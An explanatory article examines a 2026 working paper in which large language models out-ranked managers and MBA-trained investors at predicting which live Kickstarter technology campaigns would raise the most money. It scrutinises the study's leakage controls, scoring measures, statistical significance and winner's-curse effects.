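# The 2026 study in which AI models out-predicted managers and investors on startup fundraising

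## What the study claimed and why the answer was in doubt

In the autumn of 2025 three business-school researchers had 19 AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays towards products that mostly do not exist yet. The projects were still collecting money at the time, so nobody knew the answer. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, report that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of all possible pairs of projects in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, and the best of the three investors got 67%. (The paper's introduction and the universities' announcements put the best human lower, at about three in five; 67% is the figure in the results section.)

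The researchers also averaged the model's ranking with that investor's. The average was less accurate than the model's ranking alone but much more accurate than the investor's. On rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match with the true order and 0 means no relation to it, the model scored 0.74, the investor 0.45 and the average 0.67.

Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde posted their working paper, a draft shared before journal publication, on the preprint server arXiv on 2 February 2026. Csaszar is a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business; Peterson works at New York University's Stern School and Wilde at Indiana University's Kelley School. The paper's title page still carries a request not to circulate or cite it without permission. Smelser (2026) announced the result for the University of Michigan on 26 May in *AI outperformed humans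 in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. Press coverage, including an article in Tech Times, began the next day.

"If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar told Smelser. But he said that he and his co-authors were not claiming that the Kickstarter result was comparable to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. They had tested only one setting, and forecasting how business ventures will fare has no recognised champion to beat.

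### Language models and Kickstarter campaigns

The AI systems in the study were large language models. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then to give useful answers to written requests. The text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it or lets the model search the web. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives January 2025 as that model's cutoff, and the 30 campaigns opened in September and October 2025.

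The gap matters because a model that "predicts" the result of an old campaign may have had that result in its training data. Researchers call this leakage. It spoils many attempts to test models on business outcomes, since the outcomes that researchers can easily check were usually already on the web when developers collected the training text.

A Kickstarter campaign begins when the person or group running a project, called the creator, publishes a page with a description, a funding goal and a deadline at most 60 days away. Members of the public, called backers, pledge money, often in return for a reward such as the finished product. Kickstarter collects the pledges only if they reach the goal by the deadline; otherwise backers pay nothing. The goal and deadline cannot change after launch, according to Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?*, but a campaign can raise any amount above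 its goal. Backers get no shares in the company and, unlike shoppers, are not guaranteed a product. Some creators have built large companies after starting this way, and Kickstarter's *A Backer's Guide to Crowdfunding* names Peloton, Oura Ring and Allbirds among them.

Anyone considering a pledge can see the money raised so far and the number of backers alongside the pitch, as *Crowdfunding Dynamics Tracking* (2019) describes for crowdfunding generally, and outsiders can record the totals each day. The data behind *How to Succeed in Crowdfunding* (2016) include daily pledges for 74,053 Kickstarter projects. They show that pledges surge at the start and end of a campaign, with nearly 15% of the money arriving in the first hundredth of its run. The total partway through a campaign is therefore a useful hint about the final total. Csaszar and colleagues left running totals out of the summaries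 their forecasters read, along with comments and anything else that might reveal how a campaign was going.

That left a description of about 500 words for each project. The projects' final totals were very unequal. An app for finding basketball games raised $10, while a control ring for heavy users of computer keyboards raised $481,926.

### Why strategy scholars care about foresight

The researchers present the crowdfunding tournament as a test of a more general ability, strategic foresight, which they define as "the capacity to form accurate judgments about uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they unfold". Examples include predicting how an industry will develop, how a firm will perform, or what the other side will do in a negotiation.

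Foresight is central to the study of business strategy, which tries to explain why some firms earn more than their rivals. Many theories in the field hold that a firm gets ahead by seeing earlier or more accurately than others what a resource, an industry or an opportunity will be worth. A firm can also get ahead by luck, but managers cannot control luck, whereas they can try to forecast better. Csaszar and colleagues also cite evidence that firms with better forecasts are more productive, though this correlation does not by itself show which causes which.

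The paper's account of foresight comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In it, a forecaster faces many cues, such as the team's experience, the size of the market and how far along the prototype is, and has to pick out the ones that matter and weight them roughly according to how much they affect the outcome. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, who wrote the paper, had each studied how people do this, but had only compared people with other people. Csaszar and a co-author found that MBA students who considered more distinct factors made better predictions about Kickstarter ventures. Peterson found that entrepreneurs with more experience carrying out projects were worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market. Wilde found that people forecast better when they revised their beliefs as new information came in.

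There were decent reasons to think a language model would do the same job better. It has been trained on descriptions of far more products and markets than any investor will meet, and it can consider many weak cues at once. It is also more consistent than a person, who will often give two different answers when judging the same case twice. That inconsistency reduces accuracy even when the person has no particular bias.

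Sceptics such as the strategy scholars Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argued that the most important ventures may be the ones that break with past patterns. In their view, seeing the value of such ventures takes a new theory of how the world works, and a system trained on existing text has no obvious way to produce one. Others argued that some future events have no stable odds to estimate, or that experienced people's judgment depends on knowledge they pick up through practice and never write down.

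General doubts about whether AI can forecast were stronger when the paper appeared than they are now. On 5 September 2026 an AI won for the first time the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting all kinds of events, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also describes a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute which suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in such contests. It would therefore be odd to claim today that language models cannot forecast. But those systems read the news and gather data on each question, and the questions are mostly about public events, such as whether an American state will restrict the building of data centres. Judging a new product from a one-page description is a different skill,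 and success in these contests is only moderate evidence that an AI can do it well.

### The earlier study, and what agreement cannot show

Csaszar had already compared a model with investors in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, written with different co-authors (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024). The study used 138 business plans from ten rounds of a startup competition at an elite business school. Three to five judges had already scored each plan. The judges were venture capitalists and angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies). The researchers gave the same scoring form to GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in the later tournament, and averaged its scores over three runs. The form covered criteria ranging from the quality of the team to the long-run viability of the business.

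The model's scores correlated 0.52 with the judges' average scores. Agreement was among the closest on the team and the finances, and weakest on how innovative the idea was. Innovation is roughly where a sceptic would have expected trouble, but the disagreement does not show whether the model or the judges were wrong.

On a related measure, GPT-3.5 and the panel of investors agreed at 0.51, while individual judges agreed with one another at only 0.25. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the panel's score is an average of several scores, which is steadier than a single score and so correlates better with almost anything. The usual correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, implies that if single judges agree at 0.25, two separate panels of four should agree at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore did almost as well as a second panel of investors would have, which is still a striking result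 for a model of that generation.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, GPT-3.5 wrote plans instead of scoring them. The researchers took ten real applications to a European startup accelerator, kept each entrepreneur's statement of the problem and had the model write the rest. They then showed an unlabelled mix of the original and model-written versions to 250 people with investing experience. The readers rated the model's plans slightly higher, by 0.14 standard deviations, and said they were slightly more likely to invest in them.

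Both experiments measured what investors think. The 0.52 is a correlation with the judges' scores, not with how the companies later performed, although Harsh Ketkar says in *Need a Business Plan?*, an account from his own business school, Texas McCombs, that the model was also "better at predicting which plan was ultimately going to be successful". If investors and models are both too easily impressed by a confident financial projection, they would agree closely and both be wrong. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde themselves point out that, without a known outcome, the agreement in the 2024 result could come from shared biases as easily as from shared accuracy.

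Other research had only partly avoided the problem. Allen and McDonald, whose work the 2026 paper treats as the closest to its own in the strategy literature, found that models beat people in a business simulation. But a simulation has right answers only because its designers put them there. On Kickstarter, thousands of strangers would decide the outcome, which would be public within weeks.

### Five premises

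The claim became broader as it moved from the paper to the public. The abstract's phrase is "predicted fundraising success". NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* says the models forecast which new ventures will succeed, and in the announcement Smelser called the people they beat "human experts". Tech Times then reported that AI can outperform trained human panels at picking the startups that will succeed, and that adding human judgment to a strong model makes its forecasts worse.

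That version depends on five premises, any one of which could be false on its own. For example, the models might have beaten the people in the study without beating anyone who invests for a living.

1. The forecasts were real forecasts. Neither the models nor the people could have known, looked up or worked out from a running total how the campaigns would end.
2. The models were more accurate than the people, and by a margin too large to put down to the luck of which 30 projects happened to be in the sample.
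3. The people tested stand for experts. The managers came from Prolific, an online service that finds paid participants for research, and the investors were current students or recent graduates of an MBA programme.
4. Money raised on Kickstarter stands for success. A campaign's total records what backers had pledged by a deadline, before most of them had received anything, whereas people who talk about a successful startup usually have in mind a company that delivers its product and survives.
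5. Combining people with the model makes the forecast worse. The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 came from averaging two finished rankings, made separately. An investor who reads the model's reasoning and then decides whether to overrule it is doing something else.

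## How the predictions were collected before the outcomes existed

The forecasters in the tournament recorded their predictions before the outcomes existed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this kind of prospective test as the ideal way to evaluate a forecasting system. Researchers ask about future events and score the answers as the events happen.

The usual alternative is a backtest, in which researchers ask a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. Backtests are quick, which is especially appealing with startups because a young company may need eight years or more to show whether it will succeed. As *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains, a backtest assumes that the model reasons only from information available at the earlier date. A model that has read about a company's success may instead remember the outcome rather than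 forecast it.

### Why hiding the names is not enough

Telling a model to ignore what happened later works badly. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 when forecasting whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its real training cutoff, in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. The researchers had chosen 2.5% because growth had been above it in about half of past quarters, so 40% is no better than guessing. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) likewise found that none of the models it covered could reliably follow an instruction to ignore later information.

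Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue more generally that when a model has seen an outcome in training, a correct "forecast" of it could equally reflect skill or memory, and the answer alone can't show which. A wrong answer doesn't rule out memory either, because the model might have memorized the outcome and be imitating a less informed forecaster. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a partial solution. Researchers ask the model separately whether it recalls which way the outcome went, then check whether its forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. This can reveal that memory has influenced a set of forecasts, but it doesn't produce forecasts free of that influence.

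Researchers who test models on old data often anonymise it, replacing names, dates and sometimes numbers with placeholders in the hope that the model can't connect the text with what happened next. How well this works depends on the data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of an investor briefing by the furniture company Ethan Allen, with the company's name and every number, place and date removed. The model still named the company, the quarter and the year. By contrast, *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI stock trading, hid both the stock and the date, and attempts to identify both succeeded at most 1.5% of the time.

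Anonymisation only partly hides who startup founders are. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the people in *VCBench*, a test that uses the careers of past founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77.0% of a sample of successful founders before the final anonymisation and 15.1% after it. For DeepSeek-R1, without web search, the figure fell from 17.2% to 1.3%. Even a model that can't name a company may draw on what it remembers about how that company's industry fared.

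Anonymising's second weakness is that it removes useful information along with the firm's identity. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may be a sign of careful cost control. Without the name and the number, the two announcements read the same. To measure the loss, they had models estimate the risk of credit-rating downgrades from transcripts dated after the models' cutoff, so that memory could not explain the results. The models did better with the original text than with the anonymised version. A researcher who saw the same drop in a backtest might wrongly conclude that anonymising had stopped the model from using remembered outcomes.

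Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through a model's training data from leakage through the material researchers give it when it makes a forecast. A prospective test guards against the first kind about as well as any method can. The second kind needs separate precautions, because the material can still contain a strong hint about the outcome, such as how much money a campaign has raised so far.

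Prospective tests have become common for these reasons. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), for example, evaluates forecasts that models make of official statistics before each release. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and if that took eight years, the models tested would be obsolete by the end. This gives researchers a reason to favour outcomes that arrive in weeks, which is why Kickstarter suited Csaszar and colleagues.

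### From campaign page to summary

The researchers chose the 30 live campaigns in Kickstarter's Technology category that were closest to their deadlines, counting only projects that were based in the United States, had a funding goal of at least $10,000, and had launched after the training cutoffs of all the models in the study. The deadlines ran from 1 to 29 November 2025.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that people who write questions about the past, knowing what came next, tend to give away the answer by what they choose to ask. If someone asks in 2025 about an obscure startup from 2015, something probably happened to it. A rule that selects live campaigns by closing date prevents this, and the resulting sample contains many projects that nobody would have picked for their interest.

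The researchers saved each campaign page as a PDF and used software to extract any text in the images. They then asked GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, to summarize the result in 400 to 500 words under up to 13 headings, including the problem, the product, the state of development, the risks and the team. They instructed it to report only what the creators explicitly stated, without inferring or inventing features. It also had to replace every name with a phrase such as "the company" or "a partner", and leave out Kickstarter's name.

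The instructions ruled out the running totals, comments, number of backers, time remaining, funding goal and reward tiers (the amounts backers can pledge and what they get in return). For most gadgets, the reward tier is in effect the price. A campaign's total is the number of backers multiplied by the average pledge, so the forecasters had to guess the price as well as the demand.

The paper reproduces one summary in full, for an app that helps people give to charities. According to the summary, the creators have vetted the charities, a donation takes less than a minute, and the platform charges a flat 1% fee. It describes the founders as having led "people operations at a technology company that later went public". The omission of the company's name is a small example of what Wu and colleagues describe, because the value of that experience depends a good deal on which company it was. None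 of the forecasters had the name, so the omission gave neither side an obvious advantage, though it probably made the task harder for everyone.

### The double round robin

Each model compared the 30 projects two at a time, in what the researchers call a double round robin. The 30 projects make 435 pairs, and each model saw every pair twice, once in each order. That made 870 comparisons per model and 16,530 across the 19 models.

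For each comparison the model received the two summaries and a prompt that cast it as an "expert crowdfunding analyst". The prompt asked which project would raise the most money from potential customers and donors, and listed six things to assess:

- how well the product solves a real problem
- the size of the market and who is in it
- the competition
- whether the team can deliver on time
- the appeal to backers
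- the risks.

The model had to write an analysis of about 300 words and then name a winner on the last line, with no draws allowed. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict is a standard technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and it tends to improve accuracy.

A model compares the charity app with the control ring for keyboard users twice, once with each project's summary first. If it picks the ring both times, the ring gets two wins. If it picks whichever project comes first, each project gets one win, so the effect of the order cancels out.

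The app meets all 29 other projects in this way, so it can win at most 58 comparisons. Suppose that it wins both comparisons against eight projects, splits them with four and loses both to the remaining 17. It then has 8 × 2 + 4 = 20 wins. The researchers put the projects in order of wins, and that order is the model's forecast. (The app appears to be one called HPLY, which raised $6,604, the 14th-highest total of the 30. A perfect forecaster would have chosen it over each of the 16 projects below it twice, for 32 wins, so a model that gave it 20 would have been too pessimistic.)

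### How the people did the task

The managers made the same kind of comparison, but each made only three, covering six different projects. They saw the same six criteria and had to write at least 50 words of analysis before choosing. The researchers kept the answers of 346 managers, who made 1,038 comparisons in total, more than enough to cover all 870.

The crowd ranking therefore combines single choices by people who had each seen a fifth of the projects, and doesn't represent any one manager's forecast. No manager judged the same project twice, so each project's score depends on the choices of some 60 or 70 different people. Pooling that many judgments cancels much of the individual error, but not all of it. For a project in the middle of the field, chance differences in who judged it could easily shift its share of wins by six or seven percentage points, enough to scramble the order where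 many projects have similar scores. This must have made the managers' ranking somewhat less accurate, but not by enough to make a good crowd look bad.

The three investors had a different task. Each received a paper packet with one project per page, sorted the pages, and wrote down a ranking from 1 to 30 without ties. They worked on camera during a recorded video call, without AI tools or search engines.

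An investor ranking on paper can look at all 30 projects together and notice, for example, that most of them are apps, which a model comparing two summaries cannot do. Otherwise the format probably favoured the models. The researchers had the models compare projects in pairs because they consider a single ranking of everything prone to error, yet they asked the investors for a single ranking. If an investor gets tired around the fifteenth page and misjudges a project, there are no later comparisons to correct the mistake. The difference is understandable, since few people would agree to make 870 comparisons, but the researchers could also have asked the models for a direct ranking. They don't report doing so, and it is hard to say how much of the gap between the models and the investors it would have closed.

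### The dates and the deposit

All the forecasters finished within a 72-hour window, from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Csaszar and colleagues write that the campaigns were still live and the outcomes unknown throughout, but the paper's list of projects includes two campaigns with a deadline of 1 November and one with a deadline of 2 November. Forecasts for those three made late in the window could have come after the result.

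Those three projects appear in 84 of the 435 pairs. The other 27 campaigns were open for the whole window, since the next deadline was 5 November. A late forecast is a problem only if the forecaster could see the result. The models' training had ended before the campaigns began, and the investors were on camera. A manager at home could in principle have looked up a final total, which would have inflated the managers' accuracy.

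The researchers then uploaded the predictions of the models, managers and investors to Zenodo, a public archive that records when files arrive. They say they did this before the outcomes were known, but that can hardly be strictly true of the two campaigns that ended on 1 November if the upload included forecasts from 2 November. They separately registered the second sample, which tested the models on 26 later projects, and an experiment in which four models each repeated that task ten times.

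The paper calls the Zenodo records preregistrations. In many fields, a preregistration is an analysis plan that commits researchers in advance to particular measures and statistical tests. Csaszar and colleagues say only that the first record holds the predictions. Archiving the predictions prevents anyone from quietly improving a model's ranking or dropping an investor who did too well. But it does not commit the researchers to a scoring method, and that choice has some effect here because the paper's accuracy measures do not all rank the human forecasters in the same order.

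The launch dates and the archive together rule out the explanation that would most worry a sceptic, that the models remembered how the campaigns ended. The models could still use what they had learned about similar products, but human forecasters use such knowledge too.

### Whether both sides had the same information

The people and the models read the same summaries, but the accompanying instructions differed slightly, so they had what Csaszar and colleagues call "identical information" only in a narrow sense. The model's prompt mentioned crowdfunding in its first sentence. Managers read a survey introduction that referred to "startup ventures" and included the question of which one "you believe is more promising". A promising startup is different from a popular Kickstarter campaign, and a manager who had the first in mind might have preferred a sensible business with a large market to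 a gadget that enthusiasts would order immediately.

The difference was probably small. When choosing, the managers read the same question as the models, about money from "potential customers and donors". The sample summary also has a heading that begins "Why Crowdfunding". If the wording had an effect, it favoured the models.

A more serious worry is that forecasters could have looked up the campaigns. Most of the final totals did not exist yet, but the running totals were public on Kickstarter. Three campaigns closed during the window, and another 11 were due to close by 9 November. For those 11, the running total would have been close to an answer. The test therefore depended partly on forecasters being unable to find the pages. When the researchers searched Google using reasonable keywords from the summaries, the original project rarely appeared in the first several pages of results.

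A manager who got past that obstacle would have raised the crowd's score and narrowed the models' lead. A model with web search would have widened it, though the anonymous summaries would have hindered the model too. Even with search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tournament's winner, identified only about 15% of the founders in the anonymised profiles that Chen and colleagues tested. Csaszar and colleagues describe giving the models only the prompt and two summaries. They mention no search tool, but they don't explicitly say that search was off. If their description is complete, the models could not look anything up.

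The models and the people judged written summaries, whereas real backers see photographs and often a video, and may decide within seconds that a product looks well made or that its creator seems unreliable. The researchers used text because some of the models handle images poorly. This made the contest a test of reading prose, which is what language models do best, and removed cues that an experienced investor might have used. The comparison is fair for written summaries, but people might have done better with the full pages, as might the models that can read images.

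The summaries may also have leaked information about how the campaigns were doing. GPT-5 wrote them from captures of the full campaign pages, and its instructions to omit pledges, backers and comments suggest that it could see them. It might describe a campaign that had raised $400,000 with slightly more conviction than one that had raised $10, even while leaving out every number. Both the people and the models would have received any such hints, but the models may have been better at picking them up, particularly the competing versions of GPT-5. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Researchers could check by blanking out the totals and comments before GPT-5 reads the pages, then seeing whether the models' rankings get worse, but Csaszar and colleagues report no such check.

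## How much more accurate the models were

By the evening of 2 November, Csaszar and colleagues had 23 rankings of the same 30 projects: 19 from the models, three from the investors and one from the crowd of managers. Once the campaigns had closed, they used three measures to score each ranking against the money raised. The choice of measure matters because the crowd of managers comes second to last on one and is among the leaders on another.

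### Three ways to score a ranking

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For each project, take the difference between its predicted place and its true place, call it d, and square it. With n projects and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The scale runs from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for an exactly reversed one. Because the formula squares each error, one project ranked ten places off lowers the score as much as a hundred projects each ranked one place off.

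Pairwise accuracy is easier to picture. Take every possible pair of projects and count the pairs that the forecaster put in the right order (C) and in the wrong order (D), ignoring ties:

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

A pair counts the same whether the two projects finished $4 apart or $400,000 apart.

Value capture is about the money. Suppose that an investor can back only K projects and picks the K that a forecaster ranked highest:

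value capture = money raised by the forecaster's top K / money raised by the true top K

Csaszar and colleagues mostly set K at 5.

These measures can disagree badly. Here are five invented projects and two invented forecasters.

| Project | Money raised | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding bicycle | $400,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Desk lamp | $20,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Recipe app | $5,000 | 3 | 4 |
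| Travel app | $1,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Diary app | $100 | 5 | 2 |

Ana swapped the top two and got everything else right. Her squared differences add up to 2, so her rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and she has nine of the ten pairs in the right order. Ben put the bicycle first and listed the other four backwards. His squared differences add up to 20, so his correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0, and he has four of the ten pairs right.

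If each of them now backs one project, Ana picks the lamp and captures $20,000 of a possible $400,000, or 5%. Ben captures the full $400,000, a value capture of 100%, even though his ranking shows no skill by rank correlation and is worse than chance by pairwise accuracy.

### The scores

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Value capture, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | above 83% |
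| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% | above 83% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | – | – |
| Expert 3 | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Expert 2 | 0.36 | – | below 50% |
| Crowd ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Expert 1 | 0.04 | 52% | below 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 18.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.74 implies that its predictions were typically off by about six places in a field of 30, not that 74% of them were right. The typical error was about nine places for Expert 3, 11 for the crowd, and a little over 12 for a random ordering. These are root-mean-square errors calculated from the correlations, so they give extra weight to big misses. Gemini therefore made substantial errors, and the crowd's ranking as a whole was only slightly better than random.

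Gemini got roughly 343 of the 435 pairs right, about 50 more than Expert 3, who got roughly 291. Guessing would get about 217 right.

Six of the models scored above 0.60: Gemini 2.5 Pro, four members of the GPT-5 family (0.67 to 0.71), and DeepSeek's V3.2 Chat (0.62). Three of the six are the same model, GPT-5, run with different amounts of reasoning. Apart from those of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest member, the GPT-5 family's rankings correlated with one another at 0.80 or more. The six high scores are therefore weaker evidence than six high scores from unrelated systems would have been.

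Many of the other models did no better than the investors. Expert 3 matched or beat seven of the 19. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, among the most capable models of the time by most tests, scored 0.35 and 0.34, just below Expert 2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.31, and the version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast without step-by-step reasoning came last among the models at 0.25. Size was also a poor guide to a model's score. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 0.55, slightly ahead of the much larger Gemma 3 27B at 0.52.

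All 19 models beat the crowd ranking on this measure, and 18 of them beat the three investors' average of 0.28. The average model was ahead of the average investor by about 0.23, and the best model was ahead of the best investor by 0.29. The comparison of averages is more useful to anyone who can't tell in advance which model or investor will be best, though an average of only three people is unreliable.

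### Was the best investor right 60% or 67% of the time?

Expert 3's 67% conflicts with the 60% given elsewhere in the paper. Smelser, Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament* and Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) all use the lower figure.

The two figures can't both be right, and 67% fits the rest of the results better. In rankings without strange patterns, a rank correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 65% or 66% of pairs in the right order, while 60% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.30. The same conversion gives 56% for the crowd, as the paper reports.

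The source of the 60% figure is less clear. Converting Expert 2's correlation in the same way gives about 62%, and the average of 67%, 62% and 52% is 60%, so someone may have reported the average as the best investor's score. This is a guess, and the figure could also be left over from an earlier draft. In the paper's detailed results, the model led the best person by 12 percentage points, but readers of the announcements would have thought the lead was nearly 20.

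### How a poor ranking found the biggest winners

The crowd scored 85% for value capture even though its correlation was only 0.19. The list of final totals shows why both figures are correct.

Two projects raised most of the money: the control ring for keyboard users ($481,926) and a modular vacuum cleaner ($428,684). Together they raised 78% of the total for the true top five. A compact milling machine came third with $138,547, and no other project reached $75,000.

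A forecaster with both of them in its top five captures at least 78% of the value, whatever its other three choices. A forecaster with only one of them can't get above 67%, and a forecaster with neither can't get above about 27%. This explains the gap in the results, where eleven models and the crowd captured more than 83% and everyone else captured 50% or less. With K set at 5, value capture in this tournament mostly depends on whether a forecaster picked those two.

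The crowd got both questions right and not much else. Had it also put the milling machine in its top five, it would have captured about 90%. In fact, its other two scores are almost exactly what one would expect from a forecaster who put the ring and the vacuum cleaner at the top and then ordered the remaining 28 projects by drawing lots. Such a forecaster would get all 57 pairs involving the top two right and half of the other 378, which makes 246 out of 435, or 57%. Its rank correlation would average 0.19. The crowd scored 56% and 0.19. (The managers may not have had the two projects in exactly first and second place, in which case they did a bit better than lots on the rest.)

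Csaszar and colleagues reach a similar view, that the crowd's errors were mostly among the mediocre projects. Fourteen of the 30 projects raised less than $1,000 each. Together they raised $4,045, or 0.3% of the money, but pairs drawn from these 14 make up about a fifth of all the pairs. Ranking a travel app that raised $14 above one that raised $35 lowers pairwise accuracy as much as ranking it above the ring.

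The managers probably weren't just lucky to pick the top two projects, since five projects drawn at random from the 30 would include both only about once in 43 tries. But their lead over Expert 3, who captured only 50%, is weak evidence that they were good forecasters, because that score is possible only if Expert 3 had exactly one of the two big projects in the top five. The paper also shows that the crowd stayed ahead of Expert 3 on value capture for every K up to 12, but this adds little evidence because it most likely reflects Expert 3 ranking the other big project around 13th.

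The same caution applies to comparisons between models. The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning may help models spot exceptional projects, partly because Grok 4 Fast scored 89% on value capture with reasoning and 42% without it. One project accounts for most of that difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was no better than Expert 3 at ranking the whole field, but it was at or near the top of all 23 forecasters on value capture.

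Value capture is closer to what matters to an investor, since the returns from backing young companies also come mostly from a few big winners. Unfortunately, it is also the measure on which 30 projects provide the least information. The case that the models were better has to rest mainly on rank correlation, which uses all 30.

### What 30 projects can show

A different set of 30 projects would have produced different scores. To estimate how different, Csaszar and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method in which a computer randomly draws 30 projects from the original 30, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some projects appear two or three times in the new sample, and about 11 don't appear at all. The computer then recalculates the scores. After 10,000 rounds, the spread of the results shows roughly how much the scores depend on which projects were included.

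A standard approximation puts the 90% interval for Expert 3's correlation at roughly 0.16 to 0.67, and the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's at roughly 0.55 to 0.86. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether Gemini was more accurate, because both forecasters ranked the same projects. A sample full of easy cases would raise both scores together. The researchers therefore also ran the bootstrap on the difference between the scores to see how much it varies.

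Gemini's correlation was 0.55 higher than the crowd's, with a p-value of 0.001. If the two forecasters were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in a thousand, which is strong evidence by the usual standards.

The difference between Gemini and Expert 3 is 0.29, with a p-value of 0.063. That isn't statistically significant by the most common convention in the social sciences, a threshold of 0.05, but the paper uses a looser threshold of 0.10 and counts it as significant. A looser threshold is not unreasonable when the question is only whether the model is better, and the difference between 0.05 and 0.063 is small. But the evidence is only suggestive, and Smelser's phrase "significantly more accurate than the human experts" makes it sound stronger than it is.

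The sample is too small to judge smaller gaps. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 was 0.03 (p = 0.69), and even Expert 3's lead of about 0.25 over the crowd could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Of the 253 pairs of forecasters, 96 differ at the paper's significance threshold, but about 25 would have done so by chance if all the forecasters had been equally good.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of models and human crowds for using a similarly small sample of 30 questions. It cites a calculation that a forecaster whose predictions contain a good deal of random noise would beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time over 50 yes-or-no questions. A full ranking of 30 projects carries more information than 30 yes-or-no answers, but 30 projects are still too few to settle the matter.

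The bootstrap also can't correct for anything that all 30 projects have in common. They were all American technology projects that closed within one month. If language models are unusually good at predicting that sort of project, or if November 2025 was an unusually predictable month, resampling the same 30 projects would not reveal it.

### The best of 19

Another problem with the figure of 0.74 is that it is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which became the headline result because that model came first. Nobody had chosen it to represent the models before the results came in.

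Each model's score reflects both skill and luck, because some models' quirks will happen to suit these particular projects. The top model of the 19 probably has plenty of skill, but it was probably also luckier than most, so its score tends to overstate how well it would do on new projects. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

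Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 public tests of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models out of 173 shared the top score of 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of it. That may sound trivial. But the effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so a test with 30 items would inflate the top score about four times as much as an otherwise similar test with 500. (The rule applies only loosely here, because a rank correlation isn't an average over separate tasks.)

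The effect is smaller here because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) explains that when candidates' errors are positively correlated, the shared part of the error cancels out when their scores are compared. If one summary misleads all the models, it lowers all their scores without changing their order. Nineteen models that make similar mistakes therefore offer fewer chances for a lucky winner than 19 unrelated forecasters would.

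Expert 3 was also picked as the best after the results were known, though from only three experts, so the 0.45 probably overstates the investor's accuracy a little too. Hindsight arguably doesn't matter much here, because the obvious choices of model did well. Someone choosing a model in October 2025 might well have picked GPT-5 with high reasoning, which scored 0.69, or Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. But they might equally have picked Claude Opus 4.1, and then the main finding would have been that an MBA student beat the AI.

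The p-value of 0.063 doesn't account for any of this, because it is calculated as if the researchers had chosen Gemini and Expert 3 for the comparison beforehand.

### The second sample

The best remedy for the winner's curse is to test the winner again on new tasks. To validate their correction, Xu and colleagues split each set of tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other. Before correction, the top model's score on the half used for ranking was off by 2.38 percentage points on average.

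Csaszar and colleagues also ran the 19 models on a later batch of Kickstarter projects, chosen by the same rule. Four of the original 30 projects disappeared from the site, and the remaining 26 had deadlines from 26 November to 18 December 2025. As in the main tournament, two projects raised far more than the others. This time they were a camera with built-in AI and a water dispenser, and each raised over $400,000.

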